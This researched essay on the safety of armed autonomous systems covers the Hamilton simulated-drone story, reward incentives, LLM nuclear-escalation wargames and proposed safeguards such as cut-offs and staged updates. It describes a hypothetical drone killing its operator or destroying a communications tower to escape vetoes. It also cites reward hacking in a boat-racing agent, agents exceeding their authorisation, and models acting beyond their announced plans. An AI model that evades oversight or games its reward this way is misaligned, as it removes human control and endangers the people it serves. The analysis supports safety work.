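Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and worked on flight tests of robot F-16s that can dogfight, so people had reason to take him literally. Robinson and Bridgewater covered his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference on 23 and 24 May. In their account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. Training had rewarded the software for destroying sites, and Hamilton said that "it got its points by killing that threat", a line that the trade-news site Verdict also quoted. Each veto therefore kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for that, and the drone instead destroyed the communication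 tower that carried the operator's orders.

The Society's report called this "one simulated test". Its heading asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, was already here.

By 1 June the passage was spreading online. Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted it on his blog that day and later added a note that it described a thought experiment. PC Gamer ran a headline about a drone "going rogue and killing its simulated human operator". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, whose text left out the word "simulation". An attached screenshot included the word, but anyone who read only the text would have thought a drone had attacked real people.

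On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said the service had "not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". Air Force Times (2023) reported both the denial and Hamilton's correction. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. The Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from "outside the military". Full Fact had no details of who devised it.

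The story kept circulating after the correction. An Asia Times article later in June opened with "a startling simulation" in which an American weapon had turned on its operator. Further down, it mentioned that Hamilton had stressed that the case was hypothetical, but it then discussed the case alongside the Kargu-2 drones in Libya as if both were precedents, although the first event was invented and the second was unproven.

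Hamilton's correction is much more likely to be true than his first version. No record of such a simulation, or witness to it, has come to light. For a simulated drone to kill its operator, programmers would have had to put the operator into the simulated world as something a missile could hit, and to make the vetoes stop once the missile hit it. A team that wanted to practise attacks on missile sites would have had little reason to build that. Hamilton's original wording is still hard to explain, because "We were training it in simulation" is an odd way to introduce a hypothetical. The Air Force also had an obvious interest in denying the story, and Full Fact noted that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run.

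### Ten missile sites

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a drone finds 10 missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but the operator vetoes strikes on four of them.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all four vetoes | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, at a penalty of 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, at a penalty of 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
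| Cuts the radio link, with no penalty | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With a penalty of 30, the drone still earns more by killing the operator than by obeying. With a penalty of 50, it earns less, but it can earn 100 by destroying the tower that links it to the operator, because the designers didn't think to penalize that. They can add a penalty for destroying the tower, and then one for destroying the generator that powers it, but they have to think of every such workaround in advance.

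Even the penalty of 50 works only because the operator vetoed so few sites. Killing the operator pays whenever

penalty < 10 × number of vetoes

If the operator vetoes strikes on six of the 10 sites, the drone earns 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator. A more careful operator vetoes more strikes, which gives the drone more to gain from the killing. This matters in counter-insurgency, where a good operator would refuse most possible targets because they are doubtful. A penalty above 100 points would remove the incentive on a mission with 10 sites, but it might not be enough on one with 20.

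Trained software does exploit scores in this way. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled through the same few targets, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. The program had learned by trial and error that circling scored more points than racing.

### What the story takes for granted

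Hamilton's scenario requires a drone that can attack its operator or the tower. A Predator over Afghanistan could not have hit its crew in Nevada, although a ground station near its runway might have been within range. A gun at a patrol base is more worrying, because its operator may be sitting a few metres behind it. A mechanical stop, like the ones that might have saved the crews at Lohatlha, would keep the barrel from pointing at the operator, whatever the software's scoring rules.

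The system must also be able to predict that killing the operator will end the vetoes, and most current weapons do not make such predictions. Nobody has reported that Phalanx, Harpy or the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia compare long sequences of actions to find the one that would score highest.

Software could also learn the behaviour without any foresight, by trial and error over thousands of simulated missions. The simulator would have to allow the drone to kill the operator. This learning would normally happen before an army fielded the weapon, since weapons do not usually go on learning in service. The sequence Hamilton described, in which the trainers add a penalty and the drone finds a way round it, would then take place on a computer where engineers could watch it.

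Software in general is getting better at planning ahead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond what they were authorised to do during tests, though these agents controlled no weapons.

Finally, the story assumes that the drone can fire without the operator's approval and that its reward doesn't depend on that approval. Hamilton's version is muddled on this point. Killing the operator helps the drone only if it treats the lack of a reply as permission to fire. If it needs approval before each strike, killing the operator at the start earns it nothing, because a dead operator cannot approve a strike.

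Some real weapons go ahead with an attack if the operator sends no command, including Patriot in automatic mode and the Ukrainian drones that finish their approach without a link. The operator's silence brings these weapons no reward, because they are not designed to maximise a score. If designers added software that plans ahead to maximise one, most of the conditions for Hamilton's story would be in place.

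### Changing the trigger or the reward

The most dependable change is a lock on the firing circuit that opens only when it receives fresh, authenticated approval for a particular target. Cutting the link at the start then earns 0 points, and obeying earns 60. But an enemy can then disarm the weapon by jamming the link.

Designers can also count only approved sites in the score. The four vetoed sites are then worth nothing whether the operator is alive or dead, so the software gains nothing by interfering. However, points now depend on approval. If the same software writes the operator's reports, it can earn another 10 points by making a doubtful site look more threatening. The operator's pictures should therefore come straight from the camera, or through separate software that earns nothing from strikes.

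If the drone earned 10 points for every veto it obeyed, it would score 100 by obeying and could not score more by killing the operator. But the software could then collect points by proposing targets that the operator is certain to refuse. Proposing twenty empty farmhouses would earn it 200 points and give the operator 20 more false alarms to check.

All of these changes protect the operator's veto, which helps only if the operator uses it well. They would not have prevented the strike on the travellers at Uruzgan, because the ground commander approved it.

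### Language models in command of nations

Other researchers have tested whether language models, the software behind chatbots, escalate when they play national leaders in a crisis. Escalation here means a rise in violence between states, not the steps at a checkpoint.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early test of escalation by language models. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations, which chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations. To measure escalation, they scored a de-escalating action −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. The models never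 saw these scores.

The nations escalated at the start with every model, and no model showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in about one in 500 actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

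The score used to rank the models can mislead an army into picking the more violent one, because it adds up actions and so rises with a nation's activity even when none of it is violent. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent acts. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4, although its nations committed about six violent acts in each run and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

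Rivera and colleagues had no human players of their own for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Some models were more aggressive than others, and their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision.

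### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

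In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

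The rules partly explain this. The side that acts more aggressively in a turn generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Both sides lose forces in the fighting, but Payne's procedure for each turn includes no penalty for civilian deaths. As with Hamilton's drone, restraint lowers the score, so a model that never conceded may have been playing to win. This explanation does not fit Rivera and colleagues' game, where players could see no points for escalating.

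GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four of those it played against the other models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline, and the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne concludes that a model that looks safely restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. That is a sensible warning for anyone testing a weapon, though the deadline games also used different scenarios, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. The deadline was also a final turn rather than a shortage of time to think, so the result is weak evidence of how haste would affect a model at a checkpoint.

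The models did not always do what they had announced. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at high levels they went further than announced in 60 per cent of cases. A similar mismatch would matter to an operator who supervises a weapon by reading its stated plan. The game does not show whether one would occur, because the models made their announcements to an enemy, and bluffing an enemy is part of the game.

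The accidents that Payne built into the game are closer to the problems of a patrol. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, although some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose it. If a faulty gun fires at a checkpoint, the allied police down the road are in the same position as the rival state, because they can see the gunfire but not the fault that caused it.

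### A contrary result

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that the alarm about such games is overdone. They repeated the 2024 scenario without an initial conflict, using a small model called Mistral-7B, and changed only what an ordinary user can change. One change was to the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Separately, telling the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare.

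They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence does not go that far. They ran each version ten times. If a nuclear strike would still happen in one run out of ten, there is about a 35 per cent chance that ten runs would show none:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and a nation that does nothing gets an excellent score. By that measure, a gun at a checkpoint would score well if it never fired, even if it let a car bomb through. A low temperature could also cause a whole fleet to make the same mistake, because every weapon would respond in much the same way.

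Even so, fewer than 50 extra words of instruction more than halved the escalation score. Rivera and colleagues had done only limited tests of different instructions, and they said that the right prompting might have made the models safer. The early results therefore show how models behave with little guidance more than how they would behave for a careful user.

### How little this establishes about a patrol

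The opponent in these games is always a rival state, whereas nearly everyone who drives up to a patrol is harmless. The models also work from written descriptions, so the games cannot test whether software would notice that a warning sign has fallen over. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 for each decision, while soldiers at a checkpoint may have seven seconds to decide.

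The games are more relevant to a headquarters, where an officer in the position of those at Kandahar might ask a language model to summarise the radio traffic and recommend a response. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who come to rely on such advice may follow it with minimal deliberation, which would be the same automation bias that affected the Patriot crews. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and that the experiments have mostly concerned nuclear weapons. More recent work is not much closer to counter-insurgency. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, uses language models to test theories of international relations.

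Two sets of tests deal with the conduct of military operations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares the decisions of language models with the law on how armies may use force during a conflict, such as the rule that every attack must have a specific military objective. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asks models questions drawn from American military guidelines, including the Law of War and the Rules of Engagement. A model that fails such questions should not advise anyone on the use of force, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is fit to do so. The officers and crews at Uruzgan could presumably have answered them correctly, but they were wrong about who was in the vehicles.

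Researchers have simulated insurgencies for years, but without armed machines. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (2016) describes programs in which software agents represent people or groups. The agents choose actions each week, and those actions change their relations with one another. In one example, the counter-insurgent agent may gradually learn that harsh reprisals do not work. A drone trained with points for each target destroyed could not learn this, because its score would not include the harm a wrongful killing causes in later weeks.

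An experiment about patrols would have to include both a machine's decision to fire and those delayed harms. Researchers could send thousands of simulated cars towards a checkpoint, with perhaps one attacker among them, and have soldiers and software judge the same cars. They would count the warning steps each skipped, the harmless drivers each shot and the attackers each let through, then follow the village for some months. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

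## Proposals for limiting the harm when an armed machine fails

Nobody has measured how often an armed machine would wrongly fire near a patrol, so safety planners have to assume that it sometimes will and try to limit the damage. Two American papers propose different ways to do this. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes relying mainly on a person who can stop the weapon. CNA (2018), a non-profit research organisation that studies military operations, recommends safeguards throughout a weapon's life, because the people who make the final decision to fire also make mistakes.

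### Why Scharre expects mass fratricide

Scharre warns of mass fratricide, in which many weapons of one type attack their own side at about the same time. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. In a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults can combine in ways no designer foresaw, so accidents are rare but inevitable. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaky seal shut off two pumps, a closed valve blocked the emergency water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open.

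Software also introduces errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, a program of a million lines would contain 100 errors, and every copy would share them. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the computers on all eight shut down.

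When an armed machine fails, the harm continues until somebody intervenes. Scharre compares several anti-radar weapons, supposing that they all have a fault that makes them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target, and the crew can decide not to fire another. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, which makes a mistake more likely, but it can hit only one radar. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could attack one friendly radar after another until it ran out of missiles.

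Any weapon with a constant chance of failing, even a rifle, will fail if an army uses it for long enough, so the inevitability of failure does not set autonomous weapons apart. Scharre's stronger argument is that people misjudge small chances. A 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide per encounter, which sounds safe, would produce 200 incidents over two million encounters with friendly forces. The chance is also hard to estimate. At NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

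Scharre also argues that people vary too much for thousands of them to make exactly the same mistake, but this is only partly true. Hawley thought rote training had made Patriot crews likely to fail in the same situations, and at Uruzgan several people applied the same labels to the same travellers.

The Patriot shootdowns only partly support his claim that human operators quickly regained control and so prevented a mass fratricide. People did limit the harm, but only after a second fatal shootdown, ten days after the first, and the decisive order came from the Air Force rather than the crews.

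### CNA's safety net

According to CNA, about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In May 2011, soldiers at a post in Kunar province fired on girls who were using metal sickles to gather grass for their animals on a nearby ridge, killing one and wounding four. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, so the soldiers fired when they saw what looked like men digging, one of them with a weapon. Friendly fire accounted for 19 of the 109 US casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

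CNA proposes making as many decisions as possible before anyone has to fire. From 2009, US and allied forces in Afghanistan studied normal daily life in an area before an operation, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for air strikes. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent rise in casualties among friendly forces. These results are encouraging, but the paper gives no figures for them, and the changes applied to soldiers, who can adapt a plan when it no longer fits.

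CNA also identifies earlier chances to prevent the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18. Planners could have set return corridors for aircraft. An E-3 early-warning aircraft was already tracking the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system listed it as unknown, and the Patriot crew had not compared the two tracks. Before engaging, the crew could also have notified a higher headquarters, which might have had a better picture of the airspace.

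The paper describes a safety net of combined safeguards, including targeting practices, government policy, testing and attention to where an army uses the weapon. It recommends a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which armies would begin where civilians are rare or targets are easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence, and move to harder settings as they learned. Counter-insurgency would come near the end, because CNA considers telling civilians from insurgents in a city one of the most difficult tasks for such weapons.

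CNA adds that obeying the law of war is necessary but not enough. It cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. The fleet was small and at an early stage, but a sentry gun could similarly apply its rules correctly and still shoot an allied policeman who had forgotten them.

### Average harm and the worst case

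Scharre and CNA agree that a person who simply approves whatever the machine proposes is not a safeguard, as the Patriot crews had already shown. They disagree about how much a person can add at the moment of firing. Scharre wants to keep one there whenever possible, because a separate human decision for each engagement can stop a fault from repeating. CNA thinks the focus on this moment distracts from the planning that leads to most good and bad decisions.

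CNA wants governments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. If an autonomous weapon does so less often, CNA suggests, the law of war might even require armies to use it. Scharre objects that a weapon with a lower failure rate can still cause a much worse disaster.

Suppose soldiers guarding a set of bases make 10 wrongful engagements a year. Autonomous guns make only five, but there is a 1 in 50 chance each year of a shared failure that causes another 400. Their average is then

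5 + 400 ÷ 50 = 13

The guns are worse on average, but a ten-year comparison would have about an 82 per cent chance of including no shared failure, and the guns would then look twice as safe as the soldiers. CNA's comparison is still worth making because it uses real events, but it may miss rare failures, so an army needs other ways to limit their size.

### A simple estimate of the harm

Scharre lists the things that determine how much damage a failing weapon can do. A rough formula combines the main ones:

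wrongful engagements = rate × time until an effective stop × number of units with the fault

If a fault makes a sentry turret attack a friendly target every 30 seconds, and its operator takes 60 seconds to stop it, the turret could make about two attacks in that time. Across all affected units, the total cannot exceed the number of engagements for which they have ammunition.

| Situation | Calculation | Wrongful engagements |
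|---|---|---|
| One turret | 2 a minute × 1 minute × 1 turret | 2 |
| Twenty turrets | 2 a minute × 1 minute × 20 turrets | 40 |
| Twenty turrets, one engagement per authorisation | 1 engagement × 20 turrets | 20 |
| Trial release of the software to two turrets | 2 a minute × 1 minute × 2 turrets | 4 |

These are worst cases, because they assume that every turret fails at once and has a friendly target in view. The third row also assumes that each operator approves one wrong target and then notices the mistake. If the operators keep approving whatever the software proposes, the total goes back to 40.

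The stop command has to reach every turret. If one officer has to radio 20 posts in turn, at 15 seconds a call, the first turret stops after 60 seconds and the last after 345. The total number of engagements then rises from 40 to 135, or to about 90 if each turret carries ammunition for only five. A single signal that stops every turret at once would do much more good here than a slightly faster operator.

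The formula counts engagements rather than deaths. At Lohatlha, one stray burst killed nine people, so stopping the weapon after its first engagement would not have saved them.

### Limits on area, time, targets and ammunition

An area limit protects friendly troops outside a boundary from a machine that wanders or picks the wrong target. In a demonstration in Sweden in the winter of 2026, a drone picked its own target but relied on a human-drawn map, according to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other targets, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communications. People had set its parameters, and a pilot was ready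 to take over.

This was a demonstration by BAE Systems Bofors, an arms manufacturer, and Scaleout, a Swedish software company, not a combat mission. It showed that a drone can choose and attack a target within limits set by people. It is much weaker evidence that those limits would protect a patrol if the software failed, because a successful flight does not test them.

An area limit works only if the machine calculates its own position correctly. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which Tom's Hardware treats as an account of a separate test, lists drift in satellite positioning as a source of error. By averaging repeated sightings, the software still placed targets to within one or two metres. Deliberately false signals could cause a much larger error. International Business Times reports that the Russian V2U drone navigates without relying on satellites by comparing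 its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Jamming satellite signals would not disrupt this method, but snow or a demolished building could make the photographs misleading.

Nor does an area limit protect anyone inside the area, such as the three people killed near the petrol station at Zaporizhzhia.

Time limits on permission to fire reduce the risk that a machine will act on out-of-date information. A commander who expects a road to be empty until six can authorise a gun to fire until then, after which it holds fire unless somebody renews the permission. The limit fails if a patrol comes back early or if operators renew the permission out of habit.

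Restricting a weapon to certain types of target reduces the harm from misidentification, and Scharre considers weapons that attack only radars or tanks less dangerous to civilians than weapons that attack people. The targets in Scaleout's test were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Insurgents usually have none of these, and a gun restricted to pick-up trucks could easily hit the local police, who also drive them.

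Limiting a gun's ammunition caps the harm it can do even when its software and radio both fail, because it will run out whether or not anyone notices the fault. A less strict limit makes the gun pause after a set number of engagements until a person restarts it. Stock exchanges have similar circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. A large attack could likewise trip the gun's limit just when the base most needed the gun, and insurgents could trip it deliberately by sending decoys.

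A commander can combine several of these limits in an advance control directive, an idea that the Australian philosopher Kate Devitt adapted from medicine. A patient can use an advance care directive to tell doctors what to do if the patient later cannot make decisions. A commander would similarly decide beforehand, with time to think, what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions. The directive suits weapons that act too fast for a person to approve each step, and it follows CNA's advice to make decisions early.

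A directive can still fail in situations the commander did not foresee. For example, it might allow fire on armed men near the fence without making an exception for allied police. It therefore needs an expiry time and someone on duty with the authority to cancel it, especially when a new unit takes over the base.

### Arming, firing and cutting the power

Separate arming and firing circuits protect against a short circuit or a single false command. The arming circuit supplies power to the firing mechanism, and the firing circuit releases the shot. If the arming circuit is off, a fault in the firing circuit can't fire the gun. But soldiers who expect an attack at any moment may leave the gun armed all night, and then a fault in the firing circuit alone could fire it.

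The standby order given to Patriot crews in 2003 worked a little like an arming switch. According to Hawley, the order failed because the batteries were still in automatic mode, so standby was the only barrier to firing. Designers could prevent this by making a weapon return to manual firing whenever someone arms it, so that a person must choose automatic mode separately.

An independent cut-off is meant to stop a machine that no longer obeys its normal controls. Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel who worked on autonomy for the Joint Staff, warns in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that an enemy who took over a weapon's programming could turn it against the forces using it. A stop button on the operator's screen might then do nothing, because its signal passes through the same compromised software. Scharre points out that crews supervising today's automatic defences on ships and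 bases are close enough to disable them by hand. A soldier supervising a weapon from a distant headquarters could not do this.

The cut-off must share as little as possible with the gun, so that one fault does not disable both. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over a 30-foot wall and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators, which were supposed to be spares for one another. A cut-off that uses the gun's radio or battery has the same weakness. The cut-off switch also has to be somewhere the gun cannot aim, or the gun may shoot the soldier who goes to use it.

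Cutting the power stops a motor that needs electricity, but it does not recall a missile or a drone already in flight. It can also create a new danger, as with the SWORDS robot that rolled downhill. If the cut-off works by radio, an enemy who learns its code can switch off the base's defences.

### Updating a few machines at a time

Releasing software in stages limits how many machines get the same new fault. The army installs an update on two turrets, watches them for some weeks, and then installs it on the other 18. This conflicts with the wide sharing of updates that helps make networked weapons attractive. Scaleout advertises that its system can send an updated model to individual drones or whole swarms without manual intervention. It can also combine what different units have learned into a common model. A battalion that meets a new kind of camouflage can thus help all the others recognise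 it, but a mistake in the update could also reach all of them.

A trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the conditions that trigger it occur once in every 100 days that a turret is in use. Two turrets tested for 30 days provide 60 such days, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The trial would therefore miss the fault more often than not. The two turrets should also be at different bases, since some faults appear only in dust or snow, which a single base may never get. During the trial, the 18 other turrets keep the old software with its known faults, which is a poor trade-off if the update corrects an error that has already killed someone.

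Testing before release has the same difficulty. CNA thinks that traditional tests are unsuited to systems that keep changing as they learn. Hall describes US military safety reviews that begin before a weapon is developed, and a safety programme that continues throughout the weapon's life. This covers the right period, but it helps only if a software update counts as a change to the weapon. Otherwise, a gun that passed its review could later be used to guard a base while running software that was never reviewed.

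### Drills, troop positions and records

Rehearsed stop drills shorten the time it takes to stop a machine after it fails. Soldiers need to agree on the words, the radio channel and who may give the order, and they need to check that the gun has stopped. Unannounced drills are best, because operators who know when the fault will occur do not practise noticing it.

But a crew can also learn to intervene too quickly. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 took over when the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally, but their errors made it stall, and all 228 people on board died. A crew that stops the gun whenever it does something unexpected may disable a working gun during an attack. Drills should therefore include simulated attacks in which the correct response is to let the gun continue.

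Exclusion zones keep friendly troops out of places where the machine may fire, so they protect against errors that nobody has foreseen. The army can mark a zone on the ground and forbid soldiers to enter it, or it can program the weapon not to fire near them. The US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically creates a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. A person still checks each target before the system fires.

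Troops on the ground are harder to track, as at Sangin, and a patrol under fire may run through a field in an exclusion zone to reach the base. A farmer may not know that the field is off limits. Exclusion zones therefore work best where a fence also keeps people out.

Logs help investigators find a fault and check whether other machines share it. They should record what the sensors detected, which software and mode the gun was using, and what its operator ordered. A separate recorder is safer than a log written by the gun's own software, because a fault may corrupt that log too. Logs do little good if the army keeps the findings secret, as South Africa did after Lohatlha.

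Grounding every weapon of the same type after an incident stops a shared fault from causing more deaths while engineers look for it. The US Navy has shown that strict safety work can prevent accidents. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced the SUBSAFE programme to check their design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that armies could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon, since submariners are a small and specialised group.

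Grounding also takes the guns out of use at every base at once, which gives insurgents who know this a reason to provoke an incident. An army could run one program on some guns and a different program on the rest, so that it could ground one group and still use the other. But this nearly doubles the work of testing and maintenance, and both programs could still have learned the same mistake if they were trained on the same pictures.

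### When holding fire leaves allies undefended

Designers must decide in advance what a machine will do if it loses contact with its operator. Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle. A fail-safe vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A fail-dangerous one may also use limited force to defend itself. A fail-deadly one may choose and attack new targets.

In a counter-insurgency, the fail-dangerous setting is wrong to put protecting the robot first. A robot can be replaced, as Hilliker argued, and boys climbing on a stalled one in a village may only be curious. Scharre himself thinks non-lethal measures would usually be best against tampering. The choice is harder when the machine is a gun that protects people. CNA asks whether autonomous weapons should follow different rules when they defend humans, but leaves the question open.

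Holding fire prevents the gun from killing friendly people by mistake, but it also leaves soldiers without the gun's protection if the enemy attacks. In another invented example, a gun at a patrol base loses its link 100 times a year, and insurgents attack during one of those outages. If the gun holds fire, they kill four more soldiers than they would if it fired. If the gun keeps firing without supervision, it wrongly attacks in one of every 50 outages and kills one friendly person each time.

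| Setting during an outage | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Hold fire, with no replacement | 1 attack × 4 deaths = 4 |
| Keep firing without supervision | 2 wrongful engagements × 1 death = 2 |
| Hold fire while a soldier takes over a manual gun | 1 attack × 1 death = 1 |

On these numbers, requiring the gun to always hold fire is worse than having no rule, unless a soldier can take over from it. The third row is based on the assumption that a soldier with a manual gun would reduce the extra deaths from four to one. The best setting therefore depends more on the base's other defences than on the machine. Holding fire becomes much more dangerous if a commander reduces the number of guards because the gun has arrived.

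Jamming makes the choice harder. If insurgents can cause an outage whenever they want, they can time outages to coincide with their attacks. With five such attacks a year, five people would die under the policy of holding fire with a soldier in reserve, and letting the gun continue looks better again. But insurgents who know that it continues could jam it just as allied police arrive for the night shift, in the hope that it would fire on them.

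If a gun keeps firing during an outage, the worst case also becomes much worse, because no one can effectively stop it until the outage ends. In a ten-minute outage, each turret in the earlier example could make 20 wrongful engagements, and 20 turrets could make 400. Limiting each turret to enough ammunition for five engagements would cut the total to 100. The table of yearly deaths leaves out failures that affect many turrets at once, so it understates the danger of unsupervised fire.

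Whether an armed machine should fire after losing its communications link should depend on the target. Scharre doubts that an autonomous weapon against people is worth having, because a defender needs little extra time to authorise fire compared with the time attackers need to run to the position. An attacker running at 5 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover 200 metres, which is enough time for a soldier already at a manual gun to respond. An autonomous weapon used against people should therefore hold fire when it loses its link. This reasoning does not apply to a speeding car bomb, which covers the distance faster, but concrete barriers that force cars to slow down are better than a gun that fires without supervision.

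The case for continuing to operate after a fault is strongest for weapons that shoot at rockets or mortar rounds, because these targets leave little time to act and are unlikely to be mistaken for police. Even these weapons should stop firing if the fault is in the sensors that locate friendly aircraft. Designers can choose a different safe state for loss of the operator's radio link. The machine must then correctly identify which fault it has, and engineers should test this as carefully as they test the firing circuit.

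An allied police post outside the base may depend on the gun but have no say in its settings. If the gun holds fire, the foreign troops still have walls and rifles, while the police may have only a few sandbags. The police need to know in advance when the gun will hold fire, so that they can post their own sentries, and they need a signal when it happens. The signal should not depend on the link that has just failed. A siren or a coloured lamp on the gun's mast would be enough, although insurgents could hear or see it too.

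## The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons and its revision in 2026

The US Defense Department already requires its own forces to follow some of the safeguards that Scharre and CNA propose. Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, sets out how the armed services must test weapons that choose their own targets and who must approve them. The directive bans no type of weapon and does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but no new text had become public by early December.

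### What the 2023 text requires

The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its list of possible causes includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and human error, which covers both the broken pin at Lohatlha and the Patriot crews' trust in a wrong label. To "minimise" the risk in the directive's sense, developers must bring it down to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but need not reduce it further by building a weapon that never fires. That is sensible, because such a weapon would leave a base undefended, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable risk. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the rewrite made the Pentagon's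 research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The directive also counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement. But its definition depends on what commanders or operators meant to attack, so it covers a machine that departs from its orders more clearly than a person who gives mistaken ones. At Uruzgan, the ground commander meant to attack the three vehicles but was wrong about who was in them, so on a narrow reading that strike might not count as an unintended engagement.

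Under the directive, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon then attacks those tanks. Selecting a general class, such as one model of tank, is not enough. "Armed men within 200 metres of the fence" is also a general class, so a gun that fires at anyone who fits that description is autonomous, even though an officer wrote the description.

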